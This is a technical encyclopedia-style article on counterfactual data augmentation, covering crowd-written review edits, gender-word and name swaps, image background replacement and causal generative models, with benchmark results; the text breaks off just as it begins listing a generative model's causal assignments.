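# Counterfactual data augmentation against spurious correlations: hand-crafted edits and causal generative models

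## Spurious correlations and counterfactual samples

Counterfactual data augmentation is a machine learning technique for making classifiers less dependent on coincidences in their training data. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to label new inputs, such as naming the animal in a photograph or marking a film review as "positive". In many training sets, an incidental property of the inputs is correlated with the label, and a classifier can score well by learning that property instead of what the label names. The technique adds hypothetical examples, usually altered copies of real ones, in which the property and the label no longer go together.

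*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a common illustration, a thought experiment in which a neural network is trained on photographs where most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. The network then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches because it has learned to tell green landscapes from beige ones. This is not a malfunction in training, since a model that ignored a useful association would be wasting information unless it had been instructed to avoid that association, as Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) point out in their survey *Causal Machine Learning*.

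### Counting cows and camels

Suppose a training set has 100 photographs of cows and 100 of camels, and every photograph shows either grass or sand. Ninety of the cows and ten of the camels are on grass. A rule that ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand classifies 90 cows and 90 camels correctly, an accuracy of 90%.

Now add one copy of each photograph with the background swapped and the animal and label left alone.

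| Photographs | Cows on grass | Cows on sand | Camels on grass | Camels on sand | Accuracy of the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 originals | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| 200 swapped copies | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| All 400 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

In the combined set, half of the grass pictures show cows and half show camels, so the background rule does no better than chance. The animal's shape predicts the label as well as before, so a network now has to use it to minimise its training error.

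The counts in the middle row are equal only for a classifier that cannot tell an edited picture from a real one. If the swap leaves a visible seam, a network could apply the background rule to the originals and its reverse to the copies, and score 90% on all 400 pictures without using any features of the animals.

### Causal and non-causal attributes

An attribute of the input is causal if changing it would change the correct label, as with the animal's shape, and non-causal if it could change while the correct label stayed the same, as with the background. A spurious correlation is an association between an attribute and the label that holds in the training data but does not come from what makes the label correct, so it can fail in other data.

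These definitions depend on what would happen if something changed, which the training data alone cannot determine. Suppose a hump is visible in 90 of the 100 camel pictures (the camera angle hides the rest) and something resembling a hump appears in 10 of the cow pictures. "Hump" and "sand" now have the same counts for each label, so no statistic based only on those counts can distinguish them, even though any person would know to rely on the hump.

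Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, made this argument in general form. The standard statistical toolkit, they wrote, has no concept that separates spurious from non-spurious associations, since learning systems exploit whatever information an attribute carries about the label. In causal terms, an association is spurious if it comes from confounding, typically a common cause, rather than from a causal path between the two things. For the cows, the common cause is where the photographer stood, which influences both the animal in the frame and the ground under it. Their practical test is to intervene on the attribute and ask whether the label still applies, as it does when a seagull is moved away from the beach.

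Text classifiers can also learn spurious correlations. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that detects a medical condition from doctors' notes. The notes come from several hospitals, which differ in how often they see the condition and in how their staff write. Formatting marks therefore predict the diagnosis, and accuracy drops at hospitals that were not in the training set. But the paper does not count every association that varies between settings as spurious. In reviews, the word "boring" may weigh more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance, but it bears directly on the reviewer's opinion in both cases.

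Someone therefore has to use knowledge from outside the data to determine which attributes are causal, and for many tasks this is much harder than in the cow example.

### Edits that keep the label and edits that change it

A label-preserving edit, such as swapping the background, changes a non-causal attribute and leaves the correct label the same. A label-flipping edit changes causal attributes so that a different label becomes correct, for example by replacing the cow with a camel in the same meadow. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to make label-flipping edits to film reviews, turning negative reviews positive and positive reviews negative without unnecessary changes.

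Applying either edit once to every photograph brings the counts above to 100 in each cell, but the two edits affect the classifier differently. A cow on grass and the same cow on sand, both labelled "cow", train the classifier to ignore this change of background. If the camel pictures also happen to be brighter, brightness remains correlated with the label, because the edit left the lighting unchanged. A cow and a camel in the same meadow, with different labels, train the classifier to rely on the part that changed. Everything left untouched now occurs equally often with both labels, including attributes that nobody thought to name. However, the editor must know what makes the label correct and change only that.

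Feder and colleagues draw the same distinction for tests. An invariance test checks whether a prediction stays the same when a causally irrelevant property changes. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should flip the label and checks whether the prediction changes accordingly. A classifier that uses only spurious correlations gives the same answer to both members of a label-flipped pair, so it gets at least one wrong. For label-preserving pairs, developers can also penalize the difference between the predictions for the original *x* and the edited *x′* by adding |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| to the training objective.

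Language models now write many of these edits. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) applies this approach to natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The method finds two-word phrases that predict the label, then uses a language model to rewrite examples containing them so that the label changes. Each phrase then appears with two conflicting labels, each with a probability of about one half, as in the grass example.

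*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses both sorts of edit to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that further training can favour the better ones. A language model improves or degrades an answer on one quality that should count, and the pair is labelled to show which version is better. Such an edit can also change other properties. For instance, a more accurate answer may also be longer. The method therefore adds pairs that differ only in ways that should not matter, and labels them as ties.

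### Interventions and counterfactuals

"The same picture with another background" needs a definition, and the usual one comes from structural causal models. A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and a noise term. Kaddour and colleagues write the assignment for variable *xᵢ* as

*xᵢ* := *fᵢ*(*εᵢ*; *paᵢ*)

where *paᵢ* stands for the variable's direct causes (its "parents"), *εᵢ* for the noise, meaning everything the model leaves out, and *fᵢ* for the mechanism that combines them. The sign := marks an assignment with a direction: changing a cause changes the effect, and changing the effect does nothing to the cause. An arrow from each parent to its child turns the whole model into a graph without loops.

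For the photographs, one plausible model has four assignments. The place depends only on noise. The animal and the background each depend on the place. The image depends on the animal, the background, and noise that covers pose, light and camera angle.

An intervention, written do, replaces one assignment with a fixed value and leaves the others alone. This differs from selecting the photographs that happen to show sand, 90% of which show camels, because sand is evidence about the place. When an intervention sets the background to sand, the background no longer depends on the place, so the animals appear in their original proportions, half and half. The last row of the table above has the same property, which is why Kaddour and colleagues can describe data augmentation as a set of interventions on non-causal attributes.

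Intervening also exposes spurious correlations that have no common cause. Arjovsky and colleagues give a model with three variables. *X₁* is noise with variance σ², *Y* is *X₁* plus more noise of the same variance, and *X₂* is *Y* plus noise of variance 1. The best linear coefficient for predicting *Y* from *X₁* alone is always 1, but from *X₂* alone it is σ²/(σ² + ½), which is about 0.95 when σ² is 10 and 0.5 when σ² is ½. Because *X₂* is an effect of *Y*, setting it to a million doesn't change *Y* but ruins any prediction that gives *X₂* weight.

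An intervention describes a whole population, so an interventional model set to produce a cow on sand may return any cow on any sand. A counterfactual describes how one observed case would have looked if something had been different, for example the same cow in the same pose and light, but with sand behind her. Kaddour and colleagues explain the difference through the noise terms. An intervention draws fresh noise, while a counterfactual keeps the noise that fits the observed picture.

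Computing a counterfactual takes three steps. *Abduction* infers the noise values that could have produced the observed picture. *Action* replaces the assignment for the background with the new value. *Prediction* runs the altered model with the inferred noise to produce the new picture. The accuracy of the result depends on the assumed graph, and Kaddour and colleagues warn that common assumptions, such as the absence of hidden common causes, are often hard or impossible to verify from data.

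### Hand-crafted edits, causal generative models and what lies between

Kaddour and colleagues divide counterfactual data augmentation into two kinds. In hand-crafted augmentation, a person uses knowledge of the task to choose changes that leave the label's causes alone. In causal generative modelling, a generator of images or other data takes the form of a structural causal model (SCM), so a user can set one factor and the others change as the causal graph requires. Zhou, Wu and Ng (2023), in *Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Robust Learning*, use the same division. They say that both kinds perform competitively, but that with either one, non-causal attributes are hard to identify explicitly and training on the extra samples is inefficient.

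Hand-crafted edits and causal generative models differ in whether the causal knowledge lies in a person's choice of edit or in the generator's own structure. Kaddour and colleagues count a method by Mao and others as hand-crafted even though an image generator produces the images. In that method, a person selects which of the generator's internal controls change the background or the angle of view without changing the object.

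General-purpose language and image models fall between hand-crafted edits and causal generative models. A person still specifies the change and a learned generator still fills in the rest, but no explicit causal graph constrains the generator. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) explains that in text-guided image editing, a prompt cannot supply causal structure, so the model relies on correlations in its training data and even a minor edit can introduce spurious changes. Feder and colleagues raised a similar concern about automated text rewriting in 2021.

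Medical imaging researchers use the word "counterfactual" for both things, and Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, proposed separate names. An *image counterfactual* is any altered image that keeps the identity of the sample, and a *causal counterfactual* is one that follows from an intervention in a causal model. They also separate three ways of handling the variables nobody asked to change. Take a generator of brain scans with age and brain volume among its variables, and ask it for a smaller brain:

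- *Deterministic* conditioning changes the volume and holds age fixed, whatever the relation between them.
- *Undirected* conditioning also makes the patient older, because small volume and old age go together in the data.
- *Causal* conditioning leaves age alone, since volume does not cause age. Asked for an older patient, it would reduce the volume.

A prompt such as "change only the background" is a request for deterministic conditioning. A general-purpose generator may deliver something closer to undirected conditioning.

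### Out-of-distribution tests and worst-group accuracy

A test set with the same mix of cows, camels, grass and sand as the training set would not reveal the problem, because the background rule would score 90% again. Detecting it takes an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, on data in which the training set's correlations no longer hold. Arjovsky and colleagues define a predictor's OOD risk as its highest error over all the environments in which it might be used, a demanding standard that nobody can measure directly.

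Worst-group accuracy is a workable substitute. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides the data into groups, one for each combination of label and attribute, and reports the accuracy on the worst group. The background rule for cows and camels has an average accuracy of 90% but a worst-group accuracy of zero, because it gets every cow on sand wrong.

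The Waterbirds dataset, still a standard benchmark, pastes photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of them correctly. In 2019, a network with ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. With much stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps the network from fitting every training picture, average accuracy fell slightly to 95.7%, while accuracy on the worst group fell to 21.3%.

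Many remedies give extra weight to rare groups, so they need some examples from those groups. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, compared methods with and without the 240 training images of birds on unusual backgrounds. Without those images, accuracy on the worst group fell from 74.9% to 33.4% for ordinary training, and from 90.7% to 15.1% for a method that retrains the network's last layer on data balanced across groups. Their own method, which pastes birds onto other birds' backgrounds, still reached 92.2%. This seems the clearest practical case for augmentation, because it can supply combinations that are missing from the data.

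Large pretrained models also rely on spurious correlations, although nobody can count how often each cue appears with each label in their training data. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a test from 124 mistakes by OpenAI's GPT-4o that human reviewers traced to a misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, answered 50.0% of questions correctly on synthetic images containing such cues, against 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Some of that gap reflects how the test was built, since the researchers kept only cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. Waterbirds was not selected by model error in this way. On that benchmark, Roder and Schweighofer found that Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model from 2025, scored 86.5% on average and 70.6% on its worst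 group when prompted to ignore the background, and did significantly worse without that prompt.

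## Hand-crafted edits by people and by rules

People can bring causal knowledge to the edits that no training set contains. A reader can see that "dull" makes a film review negative and that "horror" only names the genre, even if both words predict a low rating equally well. When that reader makes the review positive by replacing "dull" and keeping "horror", the edit records this causal judgement in a form that any classifier can learn from. This doesn't require a causal graph or a trained generator. For some tasks, a person can also write the judgement as a rule, such as "swap *he* and *she*", which a computer can apply to millions of sentences.

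### Rewriting film reviews and sentence pairs

Kaushik and colleagues started from IMDb, a public collection of 50,000 film reviews. They removed the longest 20% to keep the work manageable and drew 2,500 reviews at random, half of them positive. Each review went to two workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, with three instructions:

- the opposite label must apply to the revised review
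- the text must stay coherent
- the worker must make no unnecessary changes.

The last instruction is what breaks the spurious correlations, because the genre, the plot and the actors' names stay the same in both versions.

The researchers read every revision over four weeks and rejected about 2%, because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision. For each of the other 2,440, they kept one revision, chosen at random if there were two. They used 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

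The workers did more than swap adjectives. Some changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. One changed the description of a hidden world from "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", implying that it falls short. Another put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to make the praise sarcastic. Swapping words from a list of positive and negative terms would not have produced the last two edits.

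The second task was natural language inference, using pairs from SNLI, a large dataset in which each example has a premise, a hypothesis and a label for how the hypothesis relates to the premise. For each of the two labels that did not apply, workers wrote one revision that changed only the hypothesis and another that changed only the premise. For example, the premise that students are inside a lecture hall entails "Students are indoors", and a worker produced a contradiction by moving the students in the hypothesis to a soccer field. Three other workers then judged each new pair, and the researchers settled disagreements. About 9% of the data failed these checks, which left 9,064 revised pairs made from 2,266 originals.

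### Results against the same amount of unedited data

After training on the 1,707 original reviews, a support vector machine (SVM), here a simple classifier that gives each word a weight, scored 80.0% on original reviews but 51.0% on revised ones, no better than guessing. After training on the revisions alone, it scored 91.2% on revised reviews and 58.3% on originals. This is what one would expect if the classifier relied on words like "horror". That word went with negative reviews in the original set and, because the workers did not change it, with positive reviews in the revised set.

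Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers deleted from the training reviews every passage that the workers had changed, leaving text compatible with either label. An SVM trained on this text still scored 57.8% on complete reviews, so the untouched text contained hints about the label.

Trained on originals and revisions together, the SVM reached 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on revisions. The combined set is also twice as large, so a fair comparison uses the same number of unedited reviews. The table gives results for both training sets, for the SVM and for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and researchers adapt to a task with further training.

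| Training reviews | SVM, originals | SVM, revised | BERT, originals | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and 1,700 revisions | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 revisions | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

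With the revisions in its training data, BERT scored 1.7 points lower on ordinary reviews and 9.0 points higher on revised ones than with the same quantity of unedited data. Even with 19,000 unedited reviews, it scored almost 7 points lower on revised ones than it did with the revisions. BERT also had much less to gain than the SVM, probably because its earlier training on a wide range of text had already reduced its reliance on some of the shortcuts.

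The revised test reviews are not an independent test, however, because the same pool of workers wrote them under the same instructions as the revised training reviews. A classifier could therefore improve by learning the workers' habits. Text from other sources is more informative. On Amazon product reviews, BERT scored 85.1% when trained on the combined set and 80.0% when trained on the same number of unedited reviews. It scored 82.9% and 79.3% on tweets, and 89.4% and 85.3% on Yelp reviews. Across five kinds of classifier and these three sources, the combined set did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

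The results for sentence pairs are more mixed. BERT trained on about 1,670 original pairs scored 72.2% on original pairs but 39.7% on pairs with a revised premise. Both rows of the next comparison use 8,300 training pairs.

| Training pairs | Originals | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 originals and revisions | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
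| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Training with the revisions raised scores by 20 points on revised premises and 3.5 on revised hypotheses, but lowered them by 4.3 on ordinary pairs. Training on the full SNLI set, which is about 60 times larger than the mixed set, gave better results on revised hypotheses but was still 10 points worse on revised premises.

The revised premises are difficult because they remove a particular shortcut. The researchers trained a neural network on the hypotheses alone, which should make the task impossible, since the label describes how two sentences relate. After training on all of SNLI, it scored 69.0%, twice what it would get by always giving the most common answer. It scored 60.2% when trained on 8,300 unedited hypotheses and 44.0% when trained on the mixed set. In the mixed set, three of the five versions of each pair share a hypothesis but have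 different labels, so the hypothesis alone is little help in predicting the label. In later experiments, however, models trained on the revised SNLI pairs generalised no better to other inference data than models trained on unedited pairs.

Kaushik and colleagues also checked whether editing left traces that would let a classifier treat edited reviews differently. BERT distinguished original from revised reviews with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For sentence pairs, it did about as well as always answering "revised", which is correct two times in three. The gains on Amazon and Yelp reviews, which nobody had edited, suggest that BERT learned more than a rule for spotting edits. But 77.3% is high enough that part of the improvement on the revised reviews could have come from such a rule.

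### Testing whether people change the causal words

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tried to explain why the edits helped. They began with a small linear model. A hidden common cause *z* influences two attributes, *x₁* and *x₂*, and only *x₁* influences the label *y*:

*x₁* = *bz* + noise, *x₂* = *cz* + noise, *y* = *ax₁* + noise

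An ordinary regression of *y* on both attributes gives *x₁* a weight of *a* and *x₂* a weight of zero, so the spurious correlation does no harm. If *x₁* is measured with error, however, *x₂* also gets weight, because it helps to recover the information lost in measurement. With *a*, *b*, *c* and all the noise variances set to 1, and measurement error of variance *s*, their formulas give *x₁* a weight of 3/(3 + 2*s*) and *x₂* a weight of *s*/(3 + 2*s*), or 0.6 and 0.2 when *s* = 1. The researchers argue that a network's imperfect representation of a review, learned from limited data, has a similar effect, although text contains no measurement error in the literal sense.

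An editor who sets *x₁* to a new value regardless of *z* removes the correlation between *x₁* and *x₂*. Then *x₂* is also uncorrelated with *y*, and its weight is zero however badly the classifier measures *x₁*. In a second version of the model, where the label causes the words, the editor simulates the review the writer would have written with a different opinion. The researchers admit a gap between these simple models and real text.

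The model can still be tested. If people edit the causal words, replacing those words with random ones should hurt performance on data from other sources much more than replacing the rest. An SVM trained on reviews with all the edited words randomly replaced lost about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp. When all the other words were replaced instead, it lost about 10 points on film reviews and gained 1.5 on Yelp. BERT lost 18.4 and 31.4 points in the first case, and 16.1 and 13.6 in the second.

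The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with words chosen automatically, using either the attention weights of a trained network or a measure of how strongly each word affected the network's output. This is perhaps the best evidence for human editing in these experiments, because it suggests that the editors supplied information the researchers could not have extracted from a classifier trained on the same reviews.

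Automatic rewriting was not an adequate replacement either, at least at the time. Four systems published between 2017 and 2020 turned positive reviews into negative ones and vice versa. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored 61.8% to 78.4% when its training set included these systems' output, compared with 80.0% with the same amount of unedited data and 83.3% with the human revisions. The systems were much weaker than current language models, which can follow detailed editing instructions. In an audit for *UNMASK* (2026), a human reviewer judged that 94 of 100 machine-written edits had kept the correct label.

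### Disagreement between editors

Two workers revised each review, so Kaushik and colleagues could measure how much the two workers agreed on what to change. They divided the number of positions in the text that both workers altered by the number that at least one altered. The average was 25.5%, falling from 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words to 16.2% for the longest.

Both workers can be right even when their edits overlap little. One may replace an insulting adjective where the other adds a sarcastic aside, and both revisions can be convincing. But a single revision shows only one of many ways to reverse an opinion. Any causal words that the worker left alone now appear with both labels, as the genre does, so the classifier learns to discount them too. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) shows in a simple model that editing only a few of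 the causal attributes can be worse than adding no edits. By keeping one revision per review, Kaushik and colleagues also lost some of the variety that their two workers had provided.

For some edits, the correct result is unclear. Feder and colleagues point out that any writer would find it difficult to turn a book review into a restaurant review while keeping everything else the same. They also consider changing a text from American to British English. "Colors" should become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the subject of the text counts as an effect of where its author lives. If each worker decides this by intuition, it is hard to know what the finished dataset will make a classifier robust to. Workers can also create a new shortcut while removing an old one, for instance by repeatedly using another stock phrase after being told not to use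 negation.

### The price of an edit

Revising a review took about five minutes, and revising a sentence took about four. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, for a total of $10,778, or about 94 cents for each of the 11,504 revisions in the final datasets. At the same rate, one edit for every pair in the full SNLI training set would cost roughly $470,000. In *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) describe manual editing as slow and expensive. They treat it as the method of early studies, when neural networks struggled to write good counterfactuals.

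Still, editing an existing training example can be cheaper than writing a new one. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, studied this trade-off with yes/no questions about short passages. Workers added or removed up to four words in a question so that its answer changed, and wrote several versions of each question. Other workers then answered the new questions, and the researchers dropped any that were ambiguous or could not be answered from the passage. This produced 17,000 questions from 4,000 originals.

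If a new question costs 1 unit and an edited one costs *r*, then *C* groups, each with one new question and *c* − 1 edits of it, cost

*b* = (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*) × *C*

The edited questions cost $0.20 each, and the researchers estimated that writing a new one typically costs about $0.60, so *r* is one third. A budget of $900 then pays for either 1,500 new questions or 750 new questions with three edits each, which makes 3,000 in all. Compared with the smaller set, training on the larger set made RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, about 10% more accurate on questions that experts had slightly altered and about 5% more accurate on unaltered questions from another dataset. Editing was worthwhile when it cost less than about 60% of the price of writing. When the prices were equal, the budget bought the same number of questions either way, and the two kinds of training set gave similar results. Khashabi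 and colleagues tested at most four versions of each question, and they expect diminishing returns as the versions become more alike.

### Swapping gendered words and names

A rule has a fixed cost, since someone writes it once and a program does the rest. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, introduced the name "counterfactual data augmentation" for edits of this kind. In their definition, an edit *c* turns a dataset *D* of inputs *x* and labels *y* into

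*D* ∪ {(*c*(*x*), *y*)}

The program replaces each gendered word with its partner from a hand-written list of pairs such as *he* and *she*, *king* and *queen*, and *actor* and *actress*. The edit is label-preserving: the program keeps every original and adds an altered copy with the same label.

One of their tasks was coreference resolution, finding the words in a text that refer to the same person or thing. In "The doctor ran because he is late", *he* refers to the doctor, and so should *she* if it replaces *he*. The researchers measured bias by putting dozens of occupations into such sentences and comparing a model's scores for linking the occupation to *he* and to *she*. Adding swapped copies to the training data reduced the average difference from 3.00 to 1.03 in one model and from 2.95 to 0.93 in another. Accuracy hardly changed (up 0.2 points in the first and down 0.1 in the second).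 The test somewhat favours this method because it uses the same kind of swap as the training edits.

Even this simple rule needs exceptions. "Her" becomes "him" in some sentences and "his" in others, so the program has to check the part of speech. "Queen Elizabeth" should not become "King Elizabeth", so Lu and colleagues did not swap gendered words that referred to a named person. Avoiding other errors requires knowledge about the world. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI*, a 2024 survey, repeats an example in which a swap produces a man who "has hot flashes because of menopause".

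 The copies also enlarge the dataset and lengthen training, as *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) points out.

The exception for names can itself strengthen a gender bias. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a text about Tom that includes the sentence "He is a successful and powerful executive". Because *he* refers to Tom, the rule doesn't change the sentence, so the augmented data contains it twice and the association between *he* and *executive* becomes stronger. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) describes one remedy, which is to replace names with placeholders, so that "Mary likes her mother Jan" becomes "E1 likes his father E2".

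Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped names instead. Using United States records of first names, they paired 2,500 men's names with 2,500 women's names by how common each name is and how strongly it is associated with one gender. Matching only on frequency could pair John with Taylor, a name that both men and women have, so the swap would often fail to change the gender. Matching only on gender could pair James with Sybil, so a rare name would appear everywhere James had been. A standard matching algorithm finds the set of pairs with the smallest total mismatch. A separate program identifies which words are names, so that the swap doesn't change words like "rose" and "mark" when they are used as ordinary nouns.

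Their program also swaps the words in a randomly chosen half of the documents instead of duplicating the text. This keeps each document consistent and the collection the same size. Duplication gives nearly every word an even count and leaves no word that occurs only once, unlike natural text.

The researchers tested this on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language system. They took the 1,000 words most strongly associated with one gender and measured how cleanly these still separated into a male and a female cluster after the edits. With name swaps and substitution, the separation fell by 58% on news text and by 39% on Wikipedia. But most of the gender information remained in some form, since a classifier trained to recover the original gender association of such words was still right 88.9% of the time on Wikipedia.

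Hall Maudslay and colleagues regard dependence on word lists as a basic limitation of these methods. A list that pairs *manager* with *manageress* treats *manager* as a male word, which it no longer is. Words like *uterus* have no partner, and a list of pairs leaves out people who are neither men nor women. Rules are more dependable when the shortcut has a fixed form. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) still uses exact edits for maths problems, where the shortcut is a single sentence of opinion that a program can replace or delete. It uses a language model to edit less regular text.

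### Grammatical agreement in Spanish and Hebrew

Swapping one word at a time works acceptably in English because few other words have to change with it. In Spanish, articles and adjectives agree with the noun, as in "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" ("The German engineer is very skilled", where the engineer is male). In Hebrew, verbs also agree with the noun. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) presents a four-step method for such languages.

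1. *Analyse.* A parser finds the dictionary form and grammatical tags of each word and the links between words. It marks *ingeniero* as a masculine singular noun and links it to *el*, *alemán* and *experto*.
2. *Intervene.* The program changes the tag of *ingeniero* from masculine to feminine.
3. *Infer.* A statistical model works out which other tags have to change. Here *el*, *alemán* and *experto* become feminine, while *es* and *muy* stay as they are.
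4. *Reinflect.* Another model produces the new word forms, giving "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta".

The third step is the new part. The model scores how well the tags of each pair of linked words agree. It learns these scores from ordinary parsed sentences, so nobody has to supply examples of sentences before and after the change. Each word also gets a bonus for keeping its old tag, which keeps the edit small. The program then chooses the combination of tags with the highest product of scores.

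Excluding the noun that the researchers had changed themselves, the method produced the correct form for about 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. Most errors were words it failed to change. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" ("he is an engineer and a writer"), it may make "ingeniero" feminine but leave "escritor" masculine, because two nouns joined by "and" usually need not have the same gender and the model cannot detect that both describe one person.

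Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on the edited text and compared the log-probabilities of matching phrases. The model trained on the original text gave "El ingeniero bueno" ("the good engineer", male) a log-probability 3.7 higher than the feminine "La ingeniera buena". Swapping only the noun left the gap at about 3.9, while the four-step method reduced it to 2.0. The simple swap also damaged the model's grammar, so that it now gave the incorrect "El ingeniera bueno" a higher probability than the correct masculine phrase. The four-step method reduced their measure of stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5 across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

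### Replacing the object or the background in an image

For images, a person can mark where the object is and let a rule do the rest. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, used this information to make two kinds of edit. Let *r* be a mask that is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside it, and let *x̂* be some filling material. The edited images are

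object replaced: (1 − *r*) ⊙ *x* + *r* ⊙ *x̂*

background replaced: *r* ⊙ *x* + (1 − *r*) ⊙ *x̂*

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. An image with a new background keeps its label. An image without its object has no obvious new label, since a pond with the duck removed is not a picture of some other bird. Chang and colleagues therefore labelled it "not *y*", where *y* is the original label, and added a penalty of −log(1 − *P*(*y*)). If the network still gives a picture of an empty pond a 90% probability of being a waterbird, the penalty is 2.3, and at 10% it is about 0.1. The network thus learns that water alone is not enough.

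The simplest fillings were plain grey, random noise, the region's own pixels shuffled, and tiles copied from the surrounding background. The researchers also used an existing image generator, without further training, to paint over the object. When they removed an object, they usually had to take out a whole rectangle, because a duck-shaped hole, for example, would still show the network the duck's outline.

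They tested the edits on three datasets. ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes of object, and in its hardest test every object appears on a background from a different class. For Waterbirds, they tested on birds against the "wrong" background. The third dataset contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and the test photographs come from locations that were not in the training set. The table also includes a competing method called a saliency penalty, which discourages the network from responding to pixels outside the marked region. The first two rows give accuracy, and the third gives the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well the network ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

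| Test | No edits | Object replaced | Background replaced | Both edits | Penalty alone | Both edits and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9, background from another class | 47.5 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 55.5 |
| Waterbirds, unusual background | 76.1 | 85.6 | 80.7 | 89.6 | 77.6 | 90.6 |
| Wildlife cameras, new locations (AUC) | 70.2 | 70.4 | 70.8 | 72.3 | 72.2 | 73.2 |

The edits made a large difference on Waterbirds, where people had created the spurious correlation by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Using both edits gained 13.5 points, but accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings fell from 98.4% to 94.8%. The improvement on ImageNet-9 was about half as large. On the wildlife photographs, the only one of the three datasets where the background varied naturally, the two edits together did no better than the penalty alone, and the gain of 2.1 points was about as large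 as the variation between training runs. The best result there, 74.0, came from combining the penalty with object replacement only.

On Waterbirds, painting over the bird with the image generator raised accuracy on unusual backgrounds to 85.6%, while filling the same region with shuffled pixels lowered it to 71.7%, below the result with no edits. Filling with background tiles helped on Waterbirds but hurt on ImageNet-9. Chang and colleagues concluded that object replacement works best when the result looks natural, and recommended trying several fillings. A network can probably learn that an obvious patch means "not *y*" without learning anything about backgrounds.

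More recent methods still cut and paste, but they blend the edges more carefully. *ForAug* (2025) pastes each object at a random position on its original background with the object painted out, a background from the same class, or a background from any class. It blurs the object's edge slightly to make the cut less visible, and mixes in some unedited images.

Marking objects takes work, although Chang and colleagues suggest that existing segmentation models could do much of it. Nobody has to know which part of the background is misleading, because the edits replace all of it. This only works if the shortcut is outside the marked region. If most of the cows share a coat colour, for example, changing the background would not remove that shortcut.

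## Causal generative models

Removing a shortcut such as coat colour requires an image in which a cow's coat colour is changed but its shape and the scene stay the same. Causal generative models can produce such an image because they split image generation into separate mechanisms that can each be set independently.

Causal generative models are most useful when the training data lacks a combination. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, trained an ordinary image generator on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour. If all the zeros are red, such a generator cannot produce a green one, and extra samples from it only repeat the correlation. A causal model with separate mechanisms for shape and colour can combine any shape with any colour. With three mechanisms and 1,000 classes, there are a billion possible combinations, and each mechanism can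 also vary its output within a class.

These models also make their assumptions explicit. Their builders have to specify the variables and which of them affect which, so a doctor who thinks one of the causal links is wrong can say so. A crowd worker who rewrites a film review, by contrast, never has to state which words they took to be causal. Researchers can also inspect each mechanism's output separately.

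### Separate mechanisms for shape, texture and background

Sauer and Geiger's counterfactual generative network (CGN) treats a photograph as an object's shape, its surface texture and a background. Its structural causal model (SCM) has four assignments:

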